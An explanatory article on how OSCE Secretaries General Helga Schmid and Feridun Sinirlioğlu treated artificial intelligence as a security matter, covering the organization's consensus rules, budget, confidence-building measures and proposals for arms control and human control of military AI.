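# OSCE Secretaries General Helga Schmid and Feridun Sinirlioğlu on artificial intelligence

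## What an OSCE Secretary General can do about artificial intelligence

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is an intergovernmental security body of 57 countries in North America, Europe and Asia, which it calls participating States. They include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The OSCE grew out of the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement that the two Cold War blocs and neutral countries signed in 1975, and is based in Vienna. Its staff observe elections, support arms control, advise police forces and run offices from Albania to Tajikistan. The Secretary General is its chief administrative officer and heads the Vienna staff, the Secretariat. The post carries fairly wide freedom to speak but almost no power to make decisions. Two people have held it since the end of 2020, the German diplomat Helga Schmid and the Turkish diplomat Feridun Sinirlioğlu. Both have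 spoken of artificial intelligence (AI) as a security matter.

### Who decides

The states take their decisions in four bodies. Heads of state or government meet at irregular summits, and foreign ministers meet about once a year as the Ministerial Council. Delegations in Vienna meet every week in the Permanent Council, which handles daily business, and in the Forum for Security Co-operation, which deals with military matters. All four bodies decide by consensus, which the *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". A single state can therefore block a text by objecting, but not by staying silent or being absent. Once adopted, a text is politically binding on all 57 governments.

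States have rarely used the exceptions to the consensus rule. The OSCE describes a "consensus minus one" for clear and gross violations of its commitments. The states used it in July 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia. They have never used "consensus minus two", which allows them to send two states in a dispute to conciliation against their will.

One country holds the OSCE Chairpersonship each calendar year, and its foreign minister becomes Chairman-in-Office. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026), in *Switzerland takes OSCE helm with mission to keep the organization relevant*, describes the job as mostly brokering: the Chair guides negotiations, runs the weekly Permanent Council, and seeks agreement on the budget and senior appointments. Switzerland holds the position in 2026 under Ignazio Cassis and made technology one of its priorities. The states choose each Chair by consensus and are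 supposed to do so two years ahead, but on 20 November 2026 Cassis was still presenting a proposal for the Chairs of 2027 to 2029 (OSCE, 2026).

### The Secretary General's mandate

Foreign ministers created the post in 1992 and spelled out its powers in December 2004 in the decision *Role of the OSCE Secretary General* (OSCE, 2004). The Secretary General draws authority from the states' collective decisions and acts under the guidance of the Chairman-in-Office, but has real administrative power. The Secretary General manages the Secretariat's staff, appoints directors with the Chair's consent, oversees the management of the field offices and answers to the Permanent Council for the organization's finances.

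The Secretary General may also make public statements on behalf of the whole organization, so a speech about AI needs no vote. Such a speech does not bind anyone.

Only the Chair, a state or a group of states can put forward a draft decision, so an OSCE commitment on AI would need a government to propose it. The Secretary General can help the Chair write a draft and, "in consultation with the Chairmanship", can bring any matter within the mandate to the attention of the decision-making bodies. Each year the Secretary General also presents the states with an outline of the next year's programme, and they respond with their own priorities. When Sinirlioğlu presented the outline for 2027, the British deputy ambassador, James Ford, replied that the top priority must be to support Ukraine (*OSCE Secretary General's presentation of the 2027 Programme Outline*).

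The Secretariat can also hold a conference on AI without asking the states for a decision. Under the 2006 rules, such a conference is not formally an "OSCE meeting", and the papers that come out of it are not "OSCE documents". Nor is anything the Secretariat publishes on its own account. A Secretariat paper on AI is the work of officials, but because it carries the OSCE's name, outsiders can mistake it for the common position of 57 governments.

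A Secretary General's political role depends a good deal on that year's Chair. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who held the post before Schmid, made this point as a candidate in Stephanie Liechtenstein's (2017) *Interview with Ambassador Thomas Greminger*. Asked whether the mandate should grow, he divided it into fixed administrative tasks and political ones, which depend on how much the Chairman-in-Office delegates. The states had already widened the mandate a little, allowing the Secretary General to raise issues in the Permanent Council from 2006 and to give early warnings of a crisis from 2011. Greminger saw no realistic prospect of consensus on widening it further and recommended using the existing mandate to the full. Schmid and Sinirlioğlu had roughly the same room to act on AI.

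### Three dimensions and a meeting of police experts

The OSCE divides security into three "dimensions". The politico-military dimension covers arms control, conflict prevention and the conduct of armed forces. The economic and environmental dimension covers issues such as corruption, energy and water. The human dimension covers human rights, elections, the rule of law and free media. This division shapes the organization's spending. In the 2026 budget, which the states adopted at the OSCE's *1558th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2026), the office in Astana, Kazakhstan, has 390,200 euros for politico-military activities, 389,800 for economic and environmental activities and 386,800 for the human dimension.

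OSCE officials call subjects that span several areas of the organization's work cross-dimensional. The Secretariat's part of the budget has a separate group of programmes for these, covering gender issues, human trafficking, terrorism, border security and policing. AI is also cross-dimensional, and the OSCE treated it that way before either Schmid or Sinirlioğlu became Secretary General.

About 130 people came to the Hofburg palace in Vienna on 23 September 2019 for the two-day Annual Police Experts Meeting, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement – An Ally or Adversary?* Slovakia, then the OSCE Chair, organized it with the Secretariat's police unit. They invited police officers, diplomats, technical specialists, researchers and civil society groups. The OSCE (2019) programme had three sessions: one on how police use AI, one on how criminals might use it, including for cybercrime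 and human trafficking, and one on legal, ethical, human rights and gender concerns.

The opening speakers argued that police should embrace AI to become more efficient, in strict compliance with human rights, according to the OSCE press release of that day. The tools under discussion included facial recognition, biometric identification, drones, and software that forecasts crime. In a video message, Greminger, by then Secretary General, praised algorithms that recognize missing persons or stolen cars and cited predictive policing as a promising use. He also warned that irresponsible uses could endanger liberties and privacy.

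Facial recognition shows why one department could not handle this alone. Police can use a camera system to find trafficking victims at a border, but using the same system at a demonstration raises human rights problems. A police adviser and a human rights lawyer would each see only part of the issue, so a "cross-dimensional" approach means in practice bringing them together. The 2019 meeting did that for two of the three dimensions, but its programme included little on the economic side of AI. The meeting was not binding. It was meant to result in a report that would serve as a basis for further discussion and guide the OSCE's own training and technical assistance.

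### Confidence-building measures

The OSCE's best-known instruments for military technology are confidence-building measures, which states agree on so that none of them mistakes a neighbour's exercise for the start of an attack. The measures provide states with information and generally let each one keep the forces it has. Sinirlioğlu later cited them as a precedent for AI.

The main set is the Vienna Document, which the states first adopted in 1990 and have revised several times. The last full revision was in 2011. The Luxembourg archive CVCE (2005) reproduces the version that followed the 1994 one. It opens with an annual exchange of military information, in which each state reports how its forces are organized, where units are, how many people serve in them and what major weapons they have. States also announce large exercises at least 42 days in advance. The usual threshold is 9,000 troops,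 or set numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles or guns.

Other states can then check by sending inspectors and by making evaluation visits to individual units, where the commander briefs them. The OSCE also lists demonstrations of new types of major weapons among the subjects of the 2011 revision. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, most of this applies only in Europe as far east as the Urals, the Central Asian states and the surrounding seas. The American mainland is outside this zone. According to the same article, 43 states declared in December 2020 that they wanted to update the document. That is not enough under the consensus rule, and the 2011 text is still in force.

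The states agreed on much lighter measures for computer networks. They adopted a first list in 2013 and extended it to 16 measures in March 2016, all of them voluntary. Governments share their views of the threats they face, describe their national cyber strategies and the agencies in charge, and exchange lists of the terms they use, because what one country calls "information security" another may call censorship. They also name contacts for other governments to reach during an incident, and offer consultations when one state suspects another. The 2016 additions include co-operation on protecting critical infrastructure and the reporting of software vulnerabilities.

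The difference between the two models matters a lot for AI. An inspector can count tanks, but cannot tell by looking at a drone how much of its targeting the software does. An AI measure modelled on the Vienna Document would need a way to verify code or test systems, which the existing document does not provide. The cyber model avoids this difficulty by asking states only to talk and share contact details. It is far easier to copy, but gives a suspicious government much less to rely on.

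### Bodies with their own mandates

Several OSCE bodies deal with AI without taking instructions from the Secretary General. The Representative on Freedom of the Media monitors press freedom and has run a project on AI and free expression, a subject that includes the automated removal and ranking of posts. The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), in Warsaw, observes elections and monitors human rights, so it encounters AI in campaign disinformation or surveillance. Under the 2004 decision, the Secretary General is the focal point for co-ordination among these institutions but must respect their mandates, and their heads answer to the Permanent Council. ODIHR is also large, with 15.1 million euros in the 2026 budget, compared with 39.5 million for the entire Secretariat and 1.5 million for the media representative.

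The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly is further removed from the Secretary General. It consists of members of national parliaments, decides by majority vote and sets its own procedures. Its tasks, as listed in its rules, include assessing how well the OSCE meets its objectives. It can pass a resolution on AI that several governments dislike, so such a resolution is not evidence that the 57 states agree.

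### Two terms and a gap

Both Secretaries General took over a vacant office. In July 2020 the states failed to extend the mandates of the four most senior officials, including Greminger's. SHR Monitor's *OSCE Faces Unprecedented Leadership Vacuum* describes such extensions as normally a formality. Schmid, until then Secretary General of the European Union's diplomatic service, took office that December for three years, and her term then continued until September 2024, according to the OSCE's *Helga Maria Schmid* biography. MIA's *Former Turkish foreign minister to become OSCE secretary general* (2024) reports that it was not extended further because Moscow objected.

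Catherine Fearon, the Secretariat's deputy head and director of its Conflict Prevention Centre, ran the Secretariat from 4 September 2024. Malta's foreign minister, Ian Borg, then the OSCE's Chair-in-Office, authorized the arrangement without a consensus of the participating states. The OSCE's announcement, *Chair-in-Office Ian Borg takes measures to ensure Organizational continuity amidst leadership transition* (2024), limited it to the "essential functions" of the post. Jozwiak (2024), of the broadcaster RFE/RL, described the people filling the four vacant positions as officers-in-charge with no executive powers. Anything the Secretariat did on AI that autumn was done under Fearon and is not part of either Schmid's or Sinirlioğlu's record. On 6 December 2024 the foreign ministers, meeting in Malta, agreed on Sinirlioğlu, a former foreign minister and ambassador to the United Nations, who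 became the eighth Secretary General, according to the OSCE's *Feridun H. Sinirlioğlu*.

### The budget

After 2021 the states could not agree on a budget for five years. The organization ran on what Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*, calls "provisional twelfths", monthly allotments based on the last approved budget. That budget was 138.2 million euros, so each allotment was about 11.5 million, and it did not increase as prices rose. Long-term planning suffered most. Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) recounts in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* that Russia blocked budgets mainly over the activities of ODIHR, and Armenia and Azerbaijan did so over Nagorno-Karabakh.

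In 2025 the United States also threatened to leave the OSCE. It wanted cuts of more than 10 percent and, according to Murphy's (2026) Reuters report, *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years*, a return to the organization's "core functions". It largely got the cuts. On 19 March 2026 the states adopted a budget of 123.1 million euros, 10.9 percent below that of 2021, and the OSCE (2026) announced that more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff would have to leave.

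The deadlock has not returned so far. On 27 November 2026 the states adopted a budget for 2027 (OSCE, 2026). Russia's envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, put the total at 123.2 million euros, a rise of 0.1 percent (Mamrov, 2026). But the rule that caused the deadlock is unchanged, so any one state can still block the 2028 budget.

No programme in the 2026 budget has AI in its title. The police unit behind the 2019 meeting has a total budget of 714,300 euros, about 0.6 percent of the OSCE's. A larger AI project would probably have to run on voluntary contributions, which governments pay on top of their regular dues. By December 2025, 18 countries had pledged more than 17 million euros in such contributions to a new fund for reforming the organization (OSCE, 2025). Kantaria favours voluntary contributions but wants them free of earmarks, since a government that pays for a project can also decide what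 it is about.

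## Helga Schmid and emerging technologies, 2021–2024

Helga Schmid said little specifically about artificial intelligence. When she talked about technology, she mostly used the OSCE's umbrella term "emerging technologies", which covers AI, autonomous weapons, cyber capabilities and quantum computing. Her clearest statements date from the summer of 2021, her first in office, and mainly concern arms control. She wanted the OSCE states to update the rules they had written for tanks and aircraft. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, she had other priorities, though her staff continued to work on AI.

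### The Security Chat of June 2021

On 16 June 2021 Schmid opened an online panel on arms control and emerging technologies, part of a series called OSCE Security Chats. The OSCE organized the panel with IFSH, a peace research institute at the University of Hamburg. More than 250 people took part, according to the OSCE's *Dialogue and engagement needed for addressing security threats and new technologies* (2021). Schmid described a Europe with provocative military behaviour, little transparency and deep mistrust. She argued that the existing agreements had to cover "both old and new threats, including emerging technologies", and that governments could not put this off. But she most wanted them to reverse the growth of military activity near borders. Technology was one part of her case for reviving arms control, and her quoted remarks do not single out AI.

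The panel started from the Framework for Arms Control, which the states had agreed in Lisbon 25 years earlier to tie existing agreements together and guide talks on new ones. The existing agreements included the Vienna Document and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped heavy weapons. *The Framework for Arms Control in an age of Emerging Technologies*, the OSCE's concept note, lists the Framework's four negotiating principles: sufficiency, meaning that a state keeps no more forces than its defence requires; transparency through exchanging information; verification; and limits on forces. None of these depends on a particular kind of weapon, so in theory they could apply to software too.

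In 1996, however, governments still defined arms "overwhelmingly in terms of their kinetic effects", that is, as things that shoot or explode. The organizers listed what confidence-building now also had to address, including hypersonic weapons, the weaponization of space and cyberspace, AI, and unmanned or autonomous weapon platforms. They said that fewer countries were implementing the treaties and that the Vienna Document had seen no "real modernization" since 1999, despite the 2011 revision. They also asked whether governments still considered the Framework relevant.

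The invited experts thought its methods were worth keeping but differed on what to add. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund University, proposed extending the existing measures for land and air forces to cyber forces, choosing those that can work despite the greater secrecy around cyber weapons. Maaike Verbruggen, a doctoral researcher on military technology, dealt most directly with AI, asking how states could regulate and validate AI systems, including the ways they interact through networks. Spain's ambassador, Luis Cuesta Civís, pointed out that new technology could also improve verification. Andrei Zagorski of the Russian Academy of Sciences defended the goals and methods of the 1996 text. The participants agreed on the need for dialogue.

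Schmid returned to the subject on 31 August 2021, when she opened the OSCE's yearly conference on military security (*2021 Annual Security Review Conference*, 2021). She called on all states to keep the Vienna Document relevant, "reflecting contemporary realities and technologies". She said that criminals and terrorists quickly adopt new tools, but that technology can also help to stop them, and that the OSCE was "well placed to provide a platform for exploring the new technology-security nexus". She also suggested that the OSCE use technology more to prevent conflicts. It was already flying drones over eastern Ukraine to monitor the ceasefire, though significant signal jamming affected more than 80 percent of the long-range flights in the first half of 2021.

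Schmid's offer of a "platform for exploring" was modest, but a Secretary General could offer little more without a decision by the states. Even the conference at which she made it had needed their consensus, and she pleaded with them to protect it. Before the invasion, she told the Security and Human Rights Monitor that she wanted to use her contacts among ambassadors and foreign ministers to create "informal channels of dialogue" between Russia and the West, an approach that depended on both sides being willing to talk.

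### A proposal for human control over weapons

A more ambitious idea came from outside the Secretariat. In *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, Anna Nadibaidze, a doctoral fellow at the University of Southern Denmark, proposed that the OSCE states make a political declaration to keep humans in control of the use of force. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss training and research foundation, published the essay on 18 January 2022. It had shared first prize in a competition run by the OSCE and IFSH, whose partners included a Moscow university. The essay represented her own views, not OSCE policy.

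Nadibaidze begins with weapons already in service because she thinks talk of future "killer robots" distracts from them. Many OSCE countries use air defence systems with automatic or semi-automatic features, which give their operators less control over individual targeting decisions. As armies use these systems, the practice comes to seem normal before governments have agreed on any rules. She sees legal and moral problems in this, because a machine cannot be held responsible for an unlawful attack. She also sees a safety problem, because complex weapons can fail in unforeseen ways.

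She also worries about the language governments use. France, Russia and the United Kingdom all said that humans must keep control of weapons, but they meant different things by this. France objected only to "fully" autonomous weapons. Britain called systems "autonomous" only if they could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a much narrower definition than most governments used. A country could therefore build what it considered an ordinary automated weapon, and a neighbour could see it as a lethal autonomous one and speed up its own programme. Confidence-building measures are meant to prevent such misunderstandings.

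Countries had discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but had not agreed on how to define them. The European Union and NATO were working on their own AI principles without Russia, whereas the OSCE included both Russia and the United States. Nadibaidze suggested that OSCE states begin by exchanging information about military AI, as they already did for computer networks, and then adopt a declaration or a manual of best practices. This could become part of the Vienna Document or come out of a new working group. In February 2021, the GCSP's *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments* had already recommended that states share information on the features of partially autonomous weapons and their doctrine for using them.

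Nadibaidze acknowledges several obstacles. The OSCE needs consensus, and both presidents said relations between Washington and Moscow were at their lowest point in years. Russia and Britain opposed a binding treaty, partly because it might hold back civilian technology, so she settled for a political declaration. There was also no way to verify how much control a human operator had over a weapon.

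The definition is probably the weakest part of the plan. By focusing on human control, Nadibaidze hoped to avoid the argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon. But her declaration was supposed to include a common definition of human control, and she concedes that the OSCE states had not agreed on one, so they would have argued over that term instead. A memo from the Atlantic Council (2022), an American think tank, suggested that same month that the OSCE lacked "political will" rather than dialogue. If that was right, a new working group would not have helped much. The exchange of information looks like the more realistic half of the proposal, since governments could have started it without settling any definition.

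The public record shows no government taking the declaration up during Schmid's term. Russia invaded Ukraine five weeks after the essay appeared.

### After the invasion

Schmid was due to address the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly on the morning of the invasion, 24 February 2022. In *Standing Committee Meeting* (2022), she told the parliamentarians that she would normally have described the organization's work, "But I will not talk about that today." She said the two priorities were the safety of OSCE staff in Ukraine and co-ordination with governments and other international organizations.

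The prospects for new arms control measures had been poor even before that day. Early in 2022 Poland, then the OSCE Chair, proposed a new round of talks on European security, including military confidence-building. Most states supported the proposal, but Russia blocked it, according to the OSCE's *Annual Report 2022* (2026). After the invasion Poland ran the organization on the principle of "no business as usual" and focused its meetings on the war. North Macedonia, which took over as Chair in 2023, found that states were reluctant to make new commitments while the fighting continued. It could not negotiate any new thematic decisions that year, according to the OSCE's *Annual Report 2023* (2026). An AI declaration in 2023 was therefore out of the question, whatever Schmid said in its favour.

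Her later speeches reflect these conditions. In her *Report to the 30th Ministerial Council* (2023), Schmid told the foreign ministers in Skopje about "the stranglehold that consensus-based decision-making can bring" when there is no willingness to compromise. She also said the OSCE had avoided insolvency that year only through a special fund of voluntary contributions. She did not mention AI, and she mentioned cyber security only once, in a list of further examples she could have given.

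Schmid spoke to the Parliamentary Assembly again on 22 February 2024. AI, the war in Ukraine and political prisoners topped the meeting's agenda, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Ukraine, artificial intelligence and political prisoners top the agenda* (2024). Schmid's own speech, *OSCE Parliamentary Assembly Winter Meeting* (2024), does not mention AI. The only technology issue she raised was again cyber security. She said the war had changed discussions in the OSCE "fundamentally", but rejected the charge that the organization was paralysed and gave examples from demining to trafficking.

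The annual reports add hardly anything. Those for 2022 and 2023 open with the Chair's reflections and have no foreword by the Secretary General. In the 2023 report, the chapter on the Secretariat's transnational threats department covers cyber security, terrorism, policing and borders but does not mention AI. The independent Representative on Freedom of the Media, by contrast, reported a collection of resources on AI and free expression, with a policy manual and guidelines for reducing harm.

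The war explains only part of Schmid's silence on AI, because she kept promoting other subjects throughout it. In 2021 she had suggested a programme to help Central Asia cope with the Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan. The ministers asked her to develop it, and by late 2023 it had 77 million euros' worth of projects. In July 2023 she hosted a high-level conference on climate and security, an area where ministers had also agreed in 2021 that the OSCE should do more. In December 2023, ten years after the states adopted their first cyber security measures, she praised the use of such measures in building "concrete tools" for resilience. The states had backed work on all three subjects before the invasion. They had apparently made no comparable decision on AI, and after February 2022 she had little chance of getting one.

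### Work by the Secretariat and its partners

The Secretariat could still help to organize conferences and expert meetings. South Korea, one of the OSCE's 11 non-member partner countries in Asia and the Mediterranean, initiated the largest ones on technology. It began a series of inter-regional conferences on transnational threats in 2017.

The fourth, on how new technologies affect international security and terrorism, took place online on 14 October 2020, about two months before Schmid's appointment. Korea's foreign ministry organized it with the Secretariat's transnational threats department and its section for external co-operation. According to the OSCE (2020), the Korean ambassador for international security, Bae Jongin, warned that competition over technologies with both civilian and military uses could lead to an arms race. Alena Kupchyna, who headed the transnational threats department,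 spoke about weapons that engage the wrong target, escape their operators' control or spread to others. She also warned that excessive surveillance and profiling could violate rights such as privacy and freedom of assembly. Her remarks were more specific than anything Schmid is quoted as saying the following summer. The participants concluded that new technologies needed human rights safeguards and closer international co-operation.

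The next such conference in Vienna, on 31 May 2023, focused on democracy rather than terrorism and drew more than 120 people. The programme, the OSCE's *Inter-Regional Conference on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, had one session on international security and another on AI, free expression and human rights, including how biased algorithms can hinder equal treatment. A separate panel on online commerce discussed the privacy problems of "novel AI tools such as ChatGPT", which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The agenda covered sharing practices and finding areas for co-operation, not drafting rules. Korea continued the series in 2025.

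The Secretariat's most focused AI event of these years was a seminar in The Hague on 14 March 2024. The transnational threats department and the media freedom representative held it with the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, to examine how violent extremists use AI and how those working against extremism can use it without violating human rights. According to the OSCE (2024), the thirteen experts who presented their work said that extremists were already using AI to promote their narratives and adapted quickly because no regulation held them back. The experts also gave examples of AI tools that can help police and civil society groups, and discussed bias in the algorithms. The published summary gives no figures or individual cases, so it is hard to judge the scale of the problem from it.

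The organizers intended the experts' advice to shape the OSCE's later work on extremism, which relies heavily on teaching people to judge what they see online. The department was also preparing an online course for people outside law enforcement on open-source intelligence, the gathering of information from public sources.

The OSCE also discussed AI in its economic work in 2024. The British ambassador, Neil Holland (2024), recalled in *OSCE Economic and Environmental Forum 2024* that Russia had blocked the previous year's forum. In 2024 the states let it go ahead, with digital innovation as its theme. At the first preparatory meeting, diplomats and experts discussed AI as a tool for sustainable development. Schmid spoke there about trade routes between Europe and Central Asia and announced a project for digital transit documents and electronic queues at border checkpoints, according to El.kz's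 *Kazakhstan actively participates in preparations for OSCE Economic and Environmental Forum*. She had already left office when the forum held its concluding meeting in Prague that September, where the topics included policies to guide the use of AI.

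## Feridun Sinirlioğlu's case for dialogue on artificial intelligence, 2025–2026

Feridun Sinirlioğlu has spoken about AI by name more often than Schmid did, though usually in a sentence or two of a longer speech. He made his fullest argument in a speech in Geneva on 7 May 2026. He said that AI was developing faster than the rules for it, that the OSCE states had answered earlier technologies with confidence-building measures, and that they should approach AI in the same spirit. The comparison fits the OSCE's cyber measures fairly well but the older ones poorly. He did not propose a specific measure for AI, although six weeks later he gave the states five ideas for updating arms control.

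### How AI entered his speeches

In May 2025, five months after taking office, Sinirlioğlu addressed the third conference on emerging technologies that South Korea organized with the OSCE. More than 140 people took part in Vienna and online. According to the OSCE's *Navigating risks and harnessing potential*, they focused on AI, autonomous systems and digital innovation. Cho Koo-Rae, a South Korean vice foreign minister, argued that European and Indo-Pacific security were increasingly linked. Participants favoured strategic foresight (the structured study of possible futures) and joint action to anticipate technological risks. In his quoted remarks, Sinirlioğlu spoke of challenges "inherent in the dual-use nature of technologies", meaning that the same technology can serve both civilians and armies, but did not name AI.

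He also left AI out of his larger speeches that autumn. *Secretary General Feridun H. Sinirlioğlu’s Speech* (2025), delivered to parliamentarians in Istanbul in November, set out five priorities for renewing the OSCE, ranging from arms control to election observation. It mentioned technology only in the form of cyber security, one of the "islands of cooperation" he wanted to preserve. In December he told foreign ministers that destructive capabilities had "only increased since 1975", but that passage of *Secretary General Feridun H. Sinirlioğlu’s Report* (2025) was about nuclear weapons.

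On 25 February 2026, Sinirlioğlu told a joint meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation that strategic delivery systems, such as long-range missiles, were becoming ever more sophisticated. He then named AI, quantum computing and bioweapons as other strategic capabilities that "could potentially offer similar destructive potential" (*Secretary General Feridun H. Sinirlioğlu’s Speech*, 2026).

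This is his gravest remark about AI, and he did not explain it. Unlike a bioweapon, which kills people directly, AI would have to do its damage through something else, such as a weapon it steers or a power grid it helps to attack. The remedies he proposed were tools the OSCE already had. He wanted the states to modernize the Vienna Document and use it more systematically, and to apply the Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security, a set of norms on how states control and use their armed forces.

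The Swiss Chairpersonship, which had begun in January, probably explains part of the change, since it built the Geneva conference and a later forum in Prague around technology. But Sinirlioğlu also brought up AI at the February meeting, a regular one on military security, where the Swiss programme did not call for it.

### The argument in Geneva

The Geneva conference took place at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and drew around 200 people, according to the OSCE (2026). Sinirlioğlu began by saying that security was becoming more volatile and technology was changing at exceptional speed, two trends he called "deeply interconnected". In the OSCE's *Welcoming remarks by the Secretary General* (2026), he said that AI "could reshape the world as we know it", that drones and other autonomous systems were spreading, and that cyber capabilities were growing. He said these developments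 were already influencing military doctrine and creating new "escalation pathways", or ways for a small clash to grow into a large one.

Sinirlioğlu said the states had long understood that new technology could raise the risk of conflict, and had responded with common principles and commitments. His examples were the confidence-building measures in the Helsinki Final Act, those in the first Vienna Document, the OSCE Communications Network and the cyber measures. Governments use the network, which he dated to 1999, to exchange information quickly and securely. He said all four promote transparency, communication and co-operation. He concluded that states have to manage the risks of new technology together, because "common security requires shared norms, principles, and commitments".

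He came back to AI only after this. He said that emerging technologies were "evolving faster than the frameworks that govern them", that this was very clear with AI, and that the result was a widening gap between what technology can do and how people manage it. He wanted the states to address it through dialogue, and presented the OSCE as one of the few places where rivals still talk.

The last step of this argument has a gap. If technology is outrunning its rules, the obvious response is to write rules faster, but dialogue leads to rules only when governments want them, and in the OSCE all 57 must agree. Sinirlioğlu seems to think talking is useful even when it does not produce an agreed text. He ended with what he called the simple idea behind the OSCE, which includes the belief that "dialogue reduces risk". That is plausible for misunderstandings between armies, but less so for the pace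 at which companies develop AI, which he did not discuss.

### What he asked for

Sinirlioğlu wanted the OSCE to make foresight and horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, an integral part of its work. He asked for deeper dialogue on the governance of AI, cyber security and digital finance. He also called for an exchange of best practices on "transparency, accountability, and human oversight", and said policymakers needed to involve scientists and companies in their discussions.

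The exchange on human oversight comes closest to a confidence-building measure. Governments could, for example, tell each other at what point a person must approve an attack by an autonomous weapon. Sinirlioğlu gave no such example and did not say which OSCE body should organize the exchange.

He also listed work that the organization was already doing. He did not sort it by dimension, but most of it fits the OSCE's usual categories:

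| Dimension | Activities he named | Does he connect them to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Politico-military | Data-driven tools for early warning and conflict prevention | No |
| Economic and environmental | Good governance in the digital age, including measures against corruption and financial crime; forecasting tools for environmental and energy risks | No |
| Human | Media literacy and digital inclusion; protection of fundamental freedoms online | No |
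| Cross-dimensional | Action against criminals who misuse technology; support for cybercrime investigations; action against technology-facilitated human trafficking | No |

Some of this work may well use or address AI, most likely the work on forecasting and early warning, and the conference itself discussed AI in early warning. But a delegate could not have told from the list alone whether the OSCE had any AI projects. Sinirlioğlu was also speaking for the whole organization, and the work on online freedoms overlaps with that of the independent media freedom representative and ODIHR.

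### Testing the precedent

The history is more complicated than he made it sound. In September 2025, Sinirlioğlu had told the Forum for Security Co-operation in his *Opening remarks* (2025) that the rival blocs met in Helsinki in 1975 to address "growing risks of miscalculation leading to catastrophe". That explanation has little to do with new technology, and the early measures mainly concerned troops and their exercises. The Communications Network used new technology but was hardly a response to that technology's dangers.

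The cyber measures are the only example that really fits. Sinirlioğlu dated them to a 2016 ministerial meeting in Hamburg, but the first list dates from 2013. They are a useful precedent because the states agreed on them even though nobody can count malicious code, and extended them two years after Russia annexed Crimea, when relations were already bad. A similar list for AI is therefore conceivable, although relations have become far worse since 2022.

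*The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) proposed the information-sharing arrangements of the Cold War as one model for managing the risks of military AI, well before Sinirlioğlu made the comparison. Those arrangements suited armies, which are large, slow and visible. A country that reports 300 tanks will have about 300 next month. Such arrangements are harder to apply to software, because an update can change overnight how every drone of a certain type chooses its targets, without changing how the drones look.

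Governments also have a reason not to let others inspect their AI systems. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe a trade-off that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control generally. Each side needs transparency to confirm that the other is complying, but transparency can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The problem is probably worse for AI than for tanks. Counting a neighbour's tanks reveals little about how to destroy one, but an inspection that revealed how a program recognizes a tank might also show how to fool it. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have sometimes limited weapons despite such obstacles.

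The best reply is that confidence-building measures can be useful without any inspection of the software. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made this case in a report published by the American think tank CNAS (2021). They start from the interest all countries share in avoiding an unintended war. They concede that the measures are not "a panacea", but argue that standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems could make such a war less likely. If a government announces a test of autonomous drones near a border, its neighbour learns something useful without seeing any code. *Trust by Design*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls confidence-building measures critical because states could misjudge each other's AI capabilities and intentions.

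This reply supports a modest version of Sinirlioğlu's argument. Advance notice can help prevent an accidental war, but not a deliberate one. Russia invaded Ukraine while the Vienna Document and the cyber measures were both in force. Notifications between governments would also do little about criminals, terrorists and disinformation, which he included among the dangers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, begins its roadmap with military uses and types of risk. Sinirlioğlu skipped that step, so it is hard to tell which of the dangers he listed he expected the old approach to reduce.

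The shared norms he wants would be harder to achieve than an exchange of information. Governments have already started to write competing ones elsewhere. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the United States released a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and China proposed an alternative that October. China is not an OSCE state, so even a norm that all 57 OSCE governments accepted would leave out one of the world's leading AI powers.

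### Five ideas for arms control

On 17 June 2026 Sinirlioğlu opened the Annual Security Review Conference in Vienna, at which Schmid had spoken about technology in 2021. He spoke about a new arms race. According to the OSCE's *Opening Remarks by the Secretary General* (2026), he put global military spending at almost 3 trillion dollars in 2025, 30 percent more than in 2021, and cited a UN estimate that it would double by 2035. He said the pace of technology made matters worse, because AI was "advancing more rapidly than the rules governing it" and drones and cyber capabilities had radically changed the speed and character of war.

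Meanwhile the old agreements had fallen away. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired earlier in the year. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights, had effectively stopped working. Sinirlioğlu did not expect significant new arms control agreements in these conditions. He suggested that the states adapt the tools they still had, and offered five ideas:

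- Arms control could move from numerical balance to "reasonable sufficiency". States would keep enough forces to deter an attack and be more open about capabilities that allow a rapid offensive.
- Security-building measures could aim at destabilizing behaviour, including ambiguity and coercion, more than at broad limits on forces.
- States could go beyond exchanging static data and work towards a shared picture of the military situation, concentrating on what matters for an attack.
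- They could update the procedures for notification and risk reduction to reflect destabilizing or risky activities.
- Verification could take account of capability, readiness and mobility, because numerical approaches "no longer capture operational realities".

None of the five ideas mentions AI, but some would be easy to extend to it. For example, new notification rules could cover large trials of autonomous weapons, and openness about offensive capabilities could include the software that co-ordinates groups of drones. Reasonable sufficiency is harder to apply because it is unclear how much AI a country needs to deter an attack. The principle is also less new than his phrase "paradigm shift" suggests, since the states had already included sufficiency in their 1996 Framework for Arms Control.

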